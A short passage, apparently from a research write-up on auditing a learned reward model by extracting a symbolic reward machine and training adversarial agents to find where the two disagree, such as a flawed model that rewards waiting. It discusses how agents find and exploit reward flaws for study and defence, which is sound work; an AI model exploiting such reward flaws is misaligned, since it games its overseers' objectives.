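An adversary can also miss flaws that its environment gives it no reason to exploit. If it were trained on the flawed Key model with the treasure three steps away, it would go to the treasure, collect a reward of 96 and never reveal that the model rewards waiting. The extracted machine's table includes the 0.2 reward for waiting regardless of the layout. However, the machine treats the whole treasure zone as one symbol, so an adversary is more likely to find a corner of the zone where the reward is slightly higher.

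An auditor can train an agent whose reward at each step is the absolute difference between the network's reward and the machine's. The agent then looks for cases where the two rewards differ, using only moves that the environment allows, and each case it finds is a counterexample for the next round of extraction.
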